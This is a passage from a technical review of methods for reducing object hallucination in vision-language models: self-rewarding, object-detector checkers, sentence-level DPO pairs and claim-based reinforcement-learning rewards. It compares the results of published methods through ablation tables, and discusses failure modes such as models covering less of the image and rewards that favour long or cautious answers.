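$$R(s)=\lambda R_I(s)+(1-\lambda)R_T(s).$$

Here $R_T(s)$ is the probability the model itself gives the sentence. $R_I(s)$ measures how well the sentence matches the image according to CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.9. The answers with the highest and lowest totals form a preference pair for DPO. CSR uses the same 13,000 or so images and prompts in each round and doesn't split sentences into claims.

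Chen and colleagues' method, OSCAR, searches through possible continuations of an answer and uses two rewards. For each sentence, the reward is the policy model's estimate of the probability that the sentence mentions only objects in the image. A complete answer also gets a reward for quality, as judged by the same model, but only if every object it mentions appears in COCO's labels for the image.

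The table shows the percentage of descriptions with an invented object after each round. CSR's figures come from 500 COCO images and OSCAR's from Object HalBench.

| Round | CSR, LLaVA 1.5 7B | CSR, LLaVA 1.5 13B | OSCAR, LLaVA 1.5 7B | OSCAR, LLaVA 1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 48.3 | 49.0 | 44.8 |
| 1 | 26.6 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 36.0 | 28.6 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 28.0 | 27.6 | 5.4 |
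| 4 | 19.0 | 27.4 | – | – |
| 5 | 18.3 | 28.0 | – | – |

Most of CSR's improvement came early. For the 7B model, the first round produced 73% of the total reduction, and the changes after round 3 are within the margin of error. The 13B model stopped improving after round 3. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers also shrank, from 0.033 in the first round to 0.027 in the fifth, so later pairs provided a weaker training signal. The 7B model's descriptions shortened from roughly 89 to 82 words, but the 13B model's grew from 90 to 102, so shorter answers alone don't explain CSR's improvement. OSCAR's 7B model lost some coverage, with its Cover score on AMBER falling from 49.6 to 45.7.

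Neither method relies on self-checking alone. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the weight of the CLIP score from 0.9 to 0.1, the 7B model's hallucination rate after three rounds rose from 21.0 to 40.8. In OSCAR's single-round ablation on the 7B model, the model's own check lowered the rate from 49.0 to 46.7. Adding the search lowered it to 45.6, and adding the reward based on COCO's labels lowered it to 32.0. With the search and the COCO-based reward but no self-check, the rate was 44.0, so the self-check still mattered. But COCO's labels come from people, and Object HalBench uses the same 80 classes, so OSCAR's training reward is very close to what the benchmark tests.

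Zhou and colleagues also tried plain self-rewarding, in which LLaVA 1.5 7B chose the better of two of its own answers. This lowered the hallucination rate to 24.0, close to CSR's 21.0, whereas whole-answer scoring by the same model had barely helped in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Choosing between two answers may be easier than scoring each one. However, the self-rewarded model's score on LLaVA-Bench fell from 63.4 to 61.2, while CSR's rose to 71.1.

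There are theoretical reasons to expect the gains to level off. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, study language models that train on whichever of their own outputs pass a check. As a model improves, it produces more outputs that pass, which speeds up learning until there is little left to gain. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses a related account in which repeated self-improvement makes a model's writing and checking abilities converge. This would remove the advantage of checking over writing that self-checking depends on. It also cites a test on factual questions that found no such advantage to begin with.

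*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proves, also for language models, that repeated rounds of self-rewarding can reduce the influence of a poor starting model, because the model rewards outputs in which it has high confidence. That is reassuring if confident outputs tend to be correct, but a model that always expects a fork next to a plate may be confident about a fork that isn't there.

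Repeated rounds could therefore entrench the errors that a model can't detect. If LLaVA 1.5 removed every invented object that it can detect and no others, 61% of the inventions would remain, and its self-check would miss all of them. Training could even make these errors more common, since an answer that replaces a detectable error with an undetectable one gets a better score. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a similar failure in models rewarded for consistent answers. Their answers agreed more, but the models paid too little attention to the image.

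The danger is probably greater if the checker changes along with the policy model. RLAIF-V's checker is fixed, so it can't become more likely to accept the mistakes the policy model makes most often. OSCAR's model checks its own sentences after each update, and only the COCO labels stay fixed. Hallucination rates fell on benchmarks with human labels, which shows that the models invent fewer common objects. These results don't rule out growing blind spots for colours, positions or objects outside COCO's 80 classes. None of the three papers reports whether the checker wrongly accepts more claims from one round to the next.

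## Experiments with object detectors and other specialist tools as checkers

Checkers that resemble the policy model tend to make the same mistakes. An object detector locates objects in an image without generating text, so it should be less prone to errors that come from word associations, such as reporting a fork because the image shows a plate of broccoli. Several groups have therefore used detectors as checkers, alone or with other specialist tools.

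### How a detector checks a claim

Older detectors recognise a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector takes any short text as a query, compares it with regions of the image, and returns boxes around the best matches, each with a score. The simplest test accepts the object if the best score reaches a threshold:

$$\max_i s_i(q)\ \ge\ \tau$$

Here $s_i(q)$ is the score of box $i$ for the query $q$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. In the earlier photograph of the mug and the laptop, the query "lamp" might return one box, around the bright screen, with a score of 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would reject the lamp, while a threshold of 0.2 would accept it.

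Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* that detectors produce scores to rank boxes, and that the same object can score quite differently under different wordings. A detector's score for "lamp" is therefore not the probability that the picture contains a lamp, and a single threshold is a crude test.

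### How SENTINEL builds its pairs

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, present SENTINEL, a method that makes preference pairs from single sentences instead of whole answers. They had found that invented objects become more common as a description goes on. When they removed the invented objects from the second sentence, fewer appeared in the sentences after it. SENTINEL therefore tries to stop the first invention. It works through a description one sentence at a time:

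1. The policy model writes several candidates for the next sentence, all from the same image, prompt and preceding text.
2. A parser turns each candidate into a scene graph. From "A little black cat sits on a chair next to a table", SENTINEL keeps the cat, the chair and the table and drops "little" and "black". It also discards nouns for feelings, shapes and other things that have no box.
3. Two detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, look for each object. If both find it, it counts as real, and if neither does, it counts as hallucinated. If they disagree, SENTINEL ignores the object.
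4. A sentence with a hallucinated object becomes the rejected half of a pair. The preferred half is a sentence whose objects are all real and which mentions something from the preceding text.
5. The preferred sentence joins the description, and the process starts again from step 1.

The preceding text, or context, is thus free of detected errors in every pair. Training uses DPO with the context $c$ as part of the input. For a sentence $y$ that follows $c$,

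$$\log\pi(c,y\mid x)=\log\pi(c\mid x)+\log\pi(y\mid x,c).$$

The first term on the right is the same for both sentences, so it cancels in DPO's difference and only the new sentence affects the loss.

This checker covers much less than RLAIF-V's. Of the three descriptions of the mug, the two that mention a lamp would count as hallucinated and the short one as clean. SENTINEL could pair the short one with either of the others. But it couldn't rank the description with the white mug on the left above the one with the blue mug on the right, because it never checks colours or positions.

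### What SENTINEL achieved

Peng and colleagues built 8,600 pairs for LLaVA 1.5 7B from about 4,000 images, without human labels. After one training pass through the pairs, the answer-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 52.7 to 4.3, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 28.0% to 2.6%. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 35.5% to 14.6%. Scores on general tests held steady or rose slightly. The method also worked on newer models that already hallucinated less. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on pairs built from its own sentences, went from 15.0 to 4.7 on Object HalBench.

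Some of this improvement probably comes from the model saying less. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the published SENTINEL model and found that its coverage on AMBER had dropped from 50.5 to 43.7. When Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate how detailed the descriptions were, the average rose from 8.21 to 8.32 out of 10. However, their prompt gave it only the text, so a description could score well just by sounding detailed.

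The ablation experiments give the answer-level rate on Object HalBench for LLaVA 1.5 7B:

| What changed | Variant | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Grounding DINO and YOLO-World together | 6.6 |
| | YOLO-World alone | 12.3 |
| | Grounding DINO alone | 14.3 |
| | OmDet, a third detector, alone | 19.3 |
| Objects on which the detectors disagree | Ignored | 4.3 |
| | Treated as hallucinated | 8.3 |
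| | Treated as real | 10.3 |
| Context | Sentences without invented objects | 4.3 |
| | The sentences the model would normally write | 8.6 |
| | Sentences with invented objects | 14.3 |
| Wording | The model's own | 4.3 |
| | Both sentences rewritten by GPT-4 | 4.8 |
| Unit of comparison | One sentence after a shared context | 4.3 |
| | Whole descriptions | 10.1 |

The detector experiment has a baseline of 6.6 instead of 4.3, perhaps because it used fewer pairs. Using two detectors together gave roughly half the rate of either one alone, and on a benchmark of about 300 answers this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

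To see why agreement helps, suppose each detector is wrong about 10% of objects and their mistakes are independent. They agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of objects, and both are wrong on 1%. By discarding the other 18%, SENTINEL reduces the error rate among its labels from 10% to about 1.2%. Real detectors won't do this well, because tiny or half-hidden objects are hard for both. Forcing a verdict on the uncertain objects made results worse because one detector or the other is wrong about each of them.

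The rewriting test bears on why human-written answers did badly in the RLAIF-V ablations. GPT-4 changed the tone and phrasing of both sentences in each pair but kept the facts. The hallucination rate rose by half a point, or one or two answers out of 300. Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell from 76.1% to 75.0%, and the score on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, fell from 32.6 to 31.3. So a style foreign to the model does some harm, but far less than in RLAIF-V's experiment, where only the preferred answers had one. Style seems to be more harmful when it reveals which answer is preferred.

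SENTINEL needs a fair amount of data, since its hallucination rate was still 39.0 with 2,000 pairs. Peng and colleagues list 12.2 for RLHF-V, which used only 1,400 human corrections, but that figure may be for a different base model. In the RLAIF-V ablations, training LLaVA 1.5 7B on the same corrections lowered its rate only to 28.5.

### Whether the trained model uses the context

The context made a large difference in these experiments, which suggests that the model learns to rely on it. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, tested this on SENTINEL's published pairs. Let $m_c$ be the DPO margin, $\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]$, when the model receives the context, and $m_0$ the margin when it receives only the image and the prompt. They define the contextual preference gain as

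$$\text{CPG}=m_c-m_0.$$

The gain is positive if the context helps the model tell the good sentence from the bad one. When Qwen2-VL-2B was trained with DPO and, separately, with two of its variants, SimPO and RDPO, the gain on 2,000 training examples was close to zero for all three methods. DPO's loss rewards a large $m_c$ whether or not the context contributed to it.

Their remedy, C²-DPO, adds two terms to the loss. With $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$, the new loss is

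$$\mathcal{L}=\ell(m_c)+\lambda_c\,\ell(m_c-m_0)+\lambda_u\,\ell(m_0).$$

The middle term rewards a positive gain. The last term keeps $m_0$ high, since otherwise the model could increase the gain by getting worse without the context. The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_u$ lie between 0.3 and 0.5.

| | LLaVA 1.5 7B, Object HalBench | LLaVA 1.5 7B, AMBER | Qwen2-VL-2B, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL-2B, AMBER |
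|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL's loss | 5.9 | 14.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| C²-DPO | 4.8 | 13.8 | 1.6 | 16.1 |

The remedy lowered all four hallucination rates, but the differences on Object HalBench amount to about three answers. Ko and colleagues also chose the weights partly using scores on that benchmark, where other settings on LLaVA gave rates from 5.5 to 7.4. The rate of 4.8 is no better than the 4.3 that Peng and colleagues reported for the original loss.

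The diagnosis is also questionable, because a low gain doesn't mean the model ignores the image, which it receives in both cases. If the picture shows no lamp, a good model should prefer the sentence without a lamp whatever came before. Ko and colleagues found that models with a higher gain hallucinated less, but this is a correlation.

Their own results also show that the context matters during training. When they trained LLaVA on the same pairs without the context, its rate was 27.4 instead of 5.9. This may be compatible with the near-zero gain if the context helps by showing the model where in a description the sentences occur. Most of them come from the middle, where inventions are common. Without the context, the model learns which of two such sentences makes a better opening, and this may not carry over to later sentences. The context could therefore be useful even if it contains no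 clue about which sentence is true.

### Giving each kind of claim its own tool

SENTINEL checks only whether objects exist. Other systems send different kinds of claim to different tools. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces UniHD, which uses a commercial model to choose the tools and weigh their evidence. *CutPaste&Find* (2025) uses only models that can run offline. OmniHallu, by Yang and colleagues, has several vision-language models vote. AVES-DPO, by Lim and colleagues, uses its checks to make training pairs.

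| System | Objects | Attributes and relations | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniHD | Grounding DINO | GPT-4V or Gemini | GPT-4V or Gemini |
| CutPaste&Find | Grounding DINO, then BLIP-2 if it finds nothing | BLIP-2 and CLIP | A separate score for each claim |
| OmniHallu | Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| AVES-DPO | Grounding DINO and YOLO, then two Qwen3-VL models if they disagree | The same two Qwen3-VL models | Agreement between two checkers |

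UniHD also has a tool that reads text in the image and another that searches the web. With web search, it could look up when the Eiffel Tower opened, which a checker with only the photograph can't do. For each claim, GPT-4V or Gemini writes the queries, such as a list of objects for the detector or a question for the search engine, and then uses the results to judge the claim.

In a test on captions and answers from open models, GPT-4V alone reached a macro-F1 of 79.1 on single claims. Adding the tools raised this to 81.6, mainly because GPT-4V caught more false claims (85.3%, up from 80.0%). The tools helped most with claims about text in the image and outside facts, and least with claims about attributes, where the "tool" was GPT-4V itself answering another question. Chen and colleagues report that the checks sometimes failed because a tool supplied wrong evidence or because GPT-4V kept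 its first answer despite correct evidence against it.

CutPaste&Find asks BLIP-2 yes/no questions and uses the probability of "yes" as a score. It also compares the relevant part of the image with labelled examples of the same thing, cropped from pictures in the Visual Genome dataset. Raw scores can be low even for a correct match, as with a wooden medicine cabinet that scored only 0.558, so the system divides each score by the best score among its reference examples. If that best score were 0.805, the cabinet's adjusted score would be 0.69.

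On 50 images from POPE, CutPaste&Find answered 94.7% of the adversarial questions correctly, compared with 90.7% for Woodpecker, an earlier system that ran on GPT-4o. On all of POPE's images, CutPaste&Find's accuracy was only 81.3%. The precision and recall in the paper imply that it judged about 7% of absent objects to be present in the small sample and about 25% in the full set, so the small sample was a poor guide to its performance on the full set.

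The checker did even worse on relations. On R-Bench, a set of yes/no questions about relations, its accuracy was 79.0% for questions about the whole image and 72.3% for questions about particular objects. By the same calculation, it accepted about 30% and 45% of the false relations, respectively. It also failed on negation and on claims about several things at once. When the query was about trees without lights, it found the trees but could not separate those with lights from those without.

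Yang and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 83.0 for OmniHallu on image descriptions, compared with 78.9 for UniHD running on GPT-4.1. But OmniHallu used the newer GPT-5.2 for the final verdict. With GPT-4.1 instead, it scored 78.4, slightly below UniHD. The stronger judge therefore accounts for the whole advantage, and OmniHallu's panel of voters brought no measurable improvement over UniHD's simpler arrangement.

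### From tool verdicts to corrected answers

Unlike RLAIF-V and SENTINEL, AVES-DPO uses verdicts to correct answers rather than to rank several samples. It tells the policy model what is wrong with an answer and has the model revise it. The pair then consists of the revised answer, which is preferred, and the original.

The system checks objects first. When the two detectors disagree about an object, two Qwen3-VL models with about 30 billion parameters each check it too, and the system decides only if both Qwen3-VL models agree. These models then check the attributes and relations of objects that have passed. If an attribute or relation is wrong, the system looks in a fixed vocabulary for a correct replacement of the same type, such as another colour for a wrong colour.

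The policy model first removes or replaces the errors and then adds details it had left out. Because the added details may be hallucinated, the system checks the answer again. The 7B model gets three attempts before the system discards the example.

Lim and colleagues chose self-correction to keep the preferred answers close to what the policy model would write. For 200 of LLaVA's faulty descriptions, they compared the per-token probabilities that LLaVA assigned to the original and to each corrected version. GPT-4V's corrections were much less probable than the originals, while LLaVA's own corrections were about as probable. This fits the earlier argument that DPO is poorly suited to teaching answers the model would almost never write.

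With 5,200 pairs, the 7B model did better than SENTINEL on relations but covered even less of the image:

| LLaVA 1.5 7B on AMBER | Untrained | SENTINEL | AVES-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with a hallucination (%) | 32.5 | 14.6 | 12.6 |
| Coverage (%) | 50.5 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| Accuracy on attribute questions (%) | 77.7 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Accuracy on relation questions (%) | 58.5 | 48.7 | 66.6 |

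The relation results are to be expected if a model learns what its checker tests. However, Peng and colleagues found that SENTINEL raised F1 on the same questions from 67.7 to 70.6. The two groups used different measures, and a shift towards answering "yes" or "no" can raise one and lower the other, so the size of SENTINEL's weakness is uncertain.

The coverage figure is surprising, because AVES-DPO has a step for restoring detail. Repeated checking may be the reason, since each added detail gives an answer another chance to fail a check, and the answers that pass may be the cautious ones. AVES-DPO's advantage over SENTINEL also didn't extend to the larger model, LLaVA 1.5 13B, where 17.6% of its descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 13.2% of SENTINEL's.

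### Checkers trained for the job

HSA-DPO, whose pairs Alqahtani and colleagues re-checked, uses another kind of specialist, a model trained only to find hallucinations. According to Peng and colleagues, GPT-4V first produces labelled examples, and a smaller model learns from them to detect errors. The smaller model then finds errors in new answers, and a rewriting step corrects them. The training loss gives more weight to severe hallucinations. GPT-4V is needed only at the start, but the detector can inherit its mistakes.

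On LLaVA 1.5 13B, HSA-DPO lowered the Object HalBench rate from 46.0 to 5.3. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs lowered it to 6.7, so nearly all of the reduction came from the data and little from the severity weighting. HSA-DPO also lowered the MM-Vet score from 36.0 to 33.7, while SENTINEL's 13B model kept it at 36.2 and reached 3.3 on Object HalBench. Part of this difference may arise because a second model rewrote the preferred answer in HSA-DPO's pairs but not the rejected one.

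Yang and colleagues also trained a specialist model, starting from the open Qwen2.5-VL-7B and using human labels and the verdicts of the full OmniHallu panel. It can answer "supported", "unsupported" or "unsure". When only its doubtful cases went to the full panel, the panel had to check 34% of the samples. Unlike an object detector, this model can judge any type of claim, but it is also a vision-language model and may bring back the shared blind spots that a detector was meant to avoid.

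### Where detectors fail

**Missed objects.** Yang and colleagues reviewed 50 misclassified samples for each of their tasks. On images, most of the errors came from small or mostly hidden objects and subtle differences in attributes. A detector may also be poor at recognizing rare objects. If it misses a small spoon, a true mention of the spoon counts as a hallucination in training. The policy model then learns to leave out small objects, which may partly explain why coverage fell. SENTINEL reduces this risk by rejecting an object only when both of its detectors miss it.

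Object detectors can report objects that aren't in the image. Ren and colleagues explain that background texture, part of an outline, a neighbouring object or an oversized box can produce a high score. Peng and colleagues noticed that OmDet often detected absent objects, and it was the worst single checker in their ablation.

Object detectors can check only some of the claims that go beyond whether an object exists. Boxes around a man and a horse don't show whether he is riding it or standing behind it, and a detector can find a street sign without being able to read it. Detectors can count boxes, so UniHD can use one to check a claim about three bicycles, but SENTINEL checks only whether there is a bicycle at all. Using a vision-language model instead doesn't make relations easy to check. In OmniHallu's tests, where such models handled everything except objects, relations were still the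 hardest type and objects the easiest.

Ren and colleagues propose a method called SSAV to address false matches. It sends the detector four versions of each query: the object's name, "a photo of" it, "an image containing" it, and the name followed by "in the scene". A real lamp should score well under all four, with the boxes in the same place. If the detector has mistaken a patch of wallpaper for a lamp, the score or the position of the box is more likely to change with the wording.

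SSAV computes one score from the strength of the four responses and another from their positions. The position score is high if the best boxes overlap, most of the queries lead to the same region, and that region is clearly ahead of the second-best one. The final score is the geometric mean of the two, so a low value in either lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. With a strength of 0.8 and a position score of 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.28, while an ordinary average would be 0.45.

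They used SSAV to filter finished answers rather than to label training pairs. On 500 COCO images, it reduced the share of LLaVA 1.5 7B's descriptions that contained an invented object from 49.4% to 32.8%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 13.8% to 8.2%. If it deleted no real objects, these figures imply that it caught about 44% of the invented ones. When LLaVA 1.5 checked its own objects in a similar test, it caught about 39%. The comparison is loose because the self-check did not have to avoid deleting real objects, but it suggests that a cautious detector also misses many invented objects.

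### Errors and cost compared with a vision-language checker

A vision-language checker may confirm an invented object because it is plausible in the scene, so the policy model isn't penalized for inventing it. A detector can make the opposite error and reject a real object because it is small, which trains the policy model to say less. A benchmark that counts only invented objects misses this second problem. Detectors therefore appear most effective on Object HalBench, which tests for nearly the same thing as SENTINEL's checker.

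Detectors also need little compute. When Peng and colleagues ran one during generation, most of the extra time went into sampling candidate sentences and little into detection. SENTINEL's parser and detectors are much smaller than RLAIF-V's 34-billion-parameter checker, which has to process the image and a question for every claim. The saving is limited because both pipelines still have to sample many candidates from the policy model.

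Systems that combine several tools are slower and more expensive than a single model. Yang and colleagues estimate that checking one sample costs about $0.02 and takes 3 seconds with GPT-4.1 alone, $0.08 and 12 seconds with UniHD, and $0.12 and 15 seconds with OmniHallu. Checking ten answers to each of RLAIF-V's 16,000 instructions would cost about $19,000 with OmniHallu. The trained filter lowers this to about $8,000, or $0.05 per sample.

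## Experiments that use claim checks as reinforcement-learning rewards

RLAIF-V and SENTINEL use claim checks to decide which of two answers is better, then train the model with DPO, which uses only that ranking. Other groups turn the checks into a numerical reward and train the policy model to maximize it.

### From claim checks to a reward

In each training step, the policy model writes an answer and a checker or reward model scores it. The update makes the answer more likely if the score is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower. PPO (proximal policy optimization) estimates the expected score with a second network and limits the size of each update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) needs no second network. It samples $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares each reward $r_g$ with the group's average:

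$$A_g=r_g-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}r_k$$

$A_g$ is the advantage of answer $g$. Some versions also divide it by the spread of the rewards.

If the reward is the share of accepted claims, answer A from the three earlier descriptions of the mug has a reward of 0.75 (three of four claims accepted), B has 0.50 (two of four) and C has 1.00 (three of three). Subtracting the mean reward of 0.75 gives advantages of 0, −0.25 and +0.25. Training therefore makes B less likely and C more likely, even though C doesn't mention which side of the laptop the mug is on.

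In reinforcement learning, the size of the difference in rejected claims matters, whereas DPO would give a pair with 0 and 1 rejected claims the same weight as a pair with 0 and 6. The answers also always come from the current model, which RLAIF-V only approximates with its four rounds. But if the checker overrates some kind of answer, training can lead the policy model to produce more and more of it. A fixed set of pairs provides no new scores that could reinforce the error in this way.

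The checks also require computation throughout training. If a developer samples eight answers per image for 10,000 images, one pass produces 80,000 answers to score. The earlier methods therefore train a reward model to imitate the checker, so that scoring an answer doesn't require a separate query for every claim.

### FGAIF and penalties for single clauses

*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, April 2024) introduced one of the first such methods. ChatGPT extracts facts from each sub-sentence of an answer and sorts them into objects, attributes and relations. LLaVA 1.5 then checks each fact against the image. For each type, a sub-sentence gets an error label if any fact of that type is wrong, and a separate label if it contains no facts of that type.

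Three reward models, one for each type, learn to predict these labels from answers to 3,500 COCO images. PPO then trains LLaVA 7B on another 14,000 images. After the last word of sub-sentence $i$, the policy model receives the reward

$$R_i=-\big(w_o\,e_o^i+w_a\,e_a^i+w_r\,e_r^i\big),$$

where $e_o^i$, $e_a^i$ and $e_r^i$ are the reward models' outputs for object, attribute and relation errors, and the $w$ terms are weights. If a description of the mug ends "with a lamp behind them", the penalty falls on that clause. With DPO or a single score for the whole answer, the model would have to work out from many examples which part was wrong.

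The ablation experiment removed one reward model at a time, and also tried a single reward model that scored whole answers:

| Training | Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench | Invented share of mentioned objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three reward models | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Without the object model | 0.56 | 4.7 |
| Without the attribute model | 0.45 | 4.1 |
| Without the relation model | 0.44 | 4.2 |
| One coarse reward model | 0.60 | 4.7 |
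| No reinforcement learning | 0.67 | 4.8 |

MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so each rate has a margin of error of about ten points. The gap between 0.36 and 0.60 is too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the effects of removing the attribute or relation model. The coarse variant both merges the error types and moves the reward to the end of the answer, so the experiment can't show which change matters more.

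FGAIF's reward contains only penalties, so adding a clause without errors does not increase it. FGAIF's descriptions were less than a third as long as the original LLaVA 7B's, though about as long as LLaVA-RLHF's. Jing and Du point out that two other models in their comparison did best on CHAIR and FaithScore probably because they write short answers, and neither measure accounts for coverage.

### FeedQuill and the reward for saying more

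FeedQuill, from Ye and colleagues in March 2025, adds a reward for the amount of information. A language model splits each answer into claims, and several open vision-language models, including ones from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL families, check whether each claim is correct. The system combines their results and makes two sets of preference pairs. The preferred answer has the higher share of correct claims in the first set and more claims, correct or not, in the second.

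Each set trains its own reward model, and PPO uses the sum

$$r=c_p+0.5\,c_r,$$

where $c_p$ is the output of the correctness model and $c_r$ that of the quantity model. The policy model practises only on image descriptions, using 100,000 images. The results below are for two sizes of LLaVA 1.5. DeCapBench applies DCScore, which had tracked human ratings better than older measures did, to 400 images with detailed human descriptions.

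| Reward | DeCapBench, 7B | DeCapBench, 13B | LLaVA-Bench, 7B | LLaVA-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 24.50 | 25.55 | 65.3 | 72.8 |
| Correctness alone | 25.21 | 26.23 | 67.3 | 74.3 |
| Quantity alone | 10.03 | 15.11 | 46.2 | 56.9 |
| Both | 34.52 | 37.73 | 76.0 | 78.3 |

Rewarding correctness alone probably achieves so little because the reward is the proportion of claims that are correct. An extra claim raises the expected reward only if its probability $a$ of being correct is higher than the share $p$ of existing claims that are correct, and this threshold rises as the model improves. At $p=0.95$, adding a detail that is 90% likely to be correct lowers the expected reward, so a model that has run out of obvious facts scores higher on average by stopping.

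Now add a bonus $\lambda$ for every claim. In an answer with $n$ claims, another one pays off if

$$a>p-\lambda(n+1).$$

With $p=0.95$, $n=9$ and $\lambda=0.02$, adding a detail raises the expected reward if the detail is more than 75% likely to be correct. If the answer already has 39 claims, the threshold drops to 15%, so a bonus that grows with every claim can reward long answers for adding details that are probably false. FeedQuill's quantity reward comes from a model trained on comparisons, so it may not grow linearly, but the choice of weight still matters. The ablation shows the extreme case, where quantity is the only reward.

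Ye and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately for these runs, so readers can't tell from the scores whether the model trained on correctness alone wrote less.

They also varied which models wrote the answers used to train the reward model, with LLaVA 1.5 13B as the policy model. The policy model scored 26.32 on DeCapBench when the reward model was trained on the policy model's own answers, 34.84 with answers from other LLaVA models, and 37.73 with a mixture. In the DPO experiments, answers from other sources had mostly hurt performance. Here only the reward model learns from other models' answers, while the policy model still learns from its own, so it is less likely to pick up another model's style. More varied answers may also teach the reward model what a detailed description looks like. On MMHal-Bench, though, the policy model's own answers led to a higher score than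 the other models' answers (2.74 against 2.53).

### Whether a reward model works on other data

During reinforcement learning, a reward model must score answers unlike those it was trained on. Ye and colleagues tested reward models on one another's preference datasets, which gives some idea of how well they do this. The averages favour the six models that were also tested on their own kind of data, so the last column excludes those results.

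| Training data | Average accuracy, all six datasets (%) | Average without its own dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FeedQuill, full size | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| FeedQuill, 10,000 pairs | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| RLAIF-V | 64.5 | 63.8 |
| RLHF-V | 61.4 | 54.7 |
| HA-DPO | 57.5 | 50.3 |
| CSR | 56.3 | 50.0 |
| POVID | 55.7 | 46.9 |
| STIC | 54.6 | 45.6 |

Only the datasets built by checking claims in sampled answers did clearly better than random guessing (50%) on unfamiliar pairs. HA-DPO, POVID and STIC, which create many of their worse answers artificially, did no better than chance.

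FeedQuill also beat RLAIF-V on the five datasets other than RLAIF-V's own, averaging 72.7% with 10,000 pairs, while RLAIF-V averaged 63.8% with more than 80,000. Voting by several checkers could explain the difference, but so could the different answers or the different scoring rule. A high average doesn't guarantee good rewards, because most of the test labels came from automatic methods. For example, FeedQuill's model agreed with only 55.2% of CSR's labels, and it isn't clear whether the model or the labels were wrong.

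Increasing the reward model's training data from 5,000 to 200,000 pairs improved the trained policy model's MMHal-Bench score from 2.05 to 2.60.

### ClaimDiff-RL and the cost of omissions

A bonus for the number of claims rewards trivial details as much as important ones. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) instead penalises a caption for leaving out particular facts. A judge model lists the differences between the policy model's caption and a reference caption of the same image, then checks the image to decide which caption is right about each difference. The method counts false claims and missing facts as errors, but not correct details that the reference lacks.

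Each error has a severity. False claims usually get the highest level, omissions the middle one and matters of style the lowest, with weights of 1.6, 1.25 and 1. If the judge finds $D$ differences, and $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the weighted errors in the policy model's caption and in the reference, the two possible rewards are

$$R_{\text{rel}}=\frac12-\frac12\cdot\frac{E_A-E_B}{1.6\,D},\qquad R_{\text{actor}}=1-\frac{E_A}{1.6\,D}.$$

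The relative reward, $R_{\text{rel}}$, compares the two captions, while the actor-only reward, $R_{\text{actor}}$, counts only the policy model's errors. If there are five differences, and the policy model's caption has one false claim and one omission while the reference has one omission, then $E_A=2.85$ and $E_B=1.25$, so $R_{\text{rel}}=0.40$ and $R_{\text{actor}}=0.64$. Both rewards give some credit for useful additions, rising to 0.48 and 0.70 if the policy model adds a correct detail and the judge marks the reference for omitting it.

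*ClaimDiff-RL* started with Qwen3-VL-32B fine-tuned on captions by Gemini 3 Pro, then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 images, with eight captions per image. For comparison, it also tested a reward in which the judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. With this whole-caption reward, hallucinations fell quickly, but captions omitted more facts and became much shorter, especially when the judge had no reference. The scoring prompt included coverage as well as accuracy, so this problem can occur even when the reward accounts for coverage. However, the prompt penalised hallucinations more than omissions, and leaving out a doubtful detail is an easy way to avoid the larger penalty.

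The effect is also visible on Capability, a benchmark that tests captions on nine kinds of detail:

| Reward | Average F1 | F1 for numbers of objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Whole caption, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Whole caption, without reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Claim differences, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 |
| Claim differences, actor-only | 69.3 | 45.6 |

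The severity weights determine the balance between inventing and omitting. The developers measured both on 160 images with human-written captions, using the relative reward:

| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Each increase in the penalty for false claims reduced hallucinations but increased omissions, so the best setting depends on the use. Someone who searches for pictures by caption may prefer the first row, while a blind reader who can't check the description may prefer the last.

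The policy model could also avoid errors by hedging, which some ways of splitting answers do not prevent. *ClaimDiff-RL* allows one phrase such as "possibly" or "might be" per 90 words, and each additional one reduces the reward by about 10%. This reduced hedges from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words and hardly changed the hallucination and omission counts.

The method uses Gemini 3 Pro, not an open checker, to write the reference captions, judge captions during training and count errors in the final test. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from learning what Gemini detects. In an audit of about 300 of Gemini's labels, three experts agreed with 87%, but they reviewed only errors it reported, not ones it missed.

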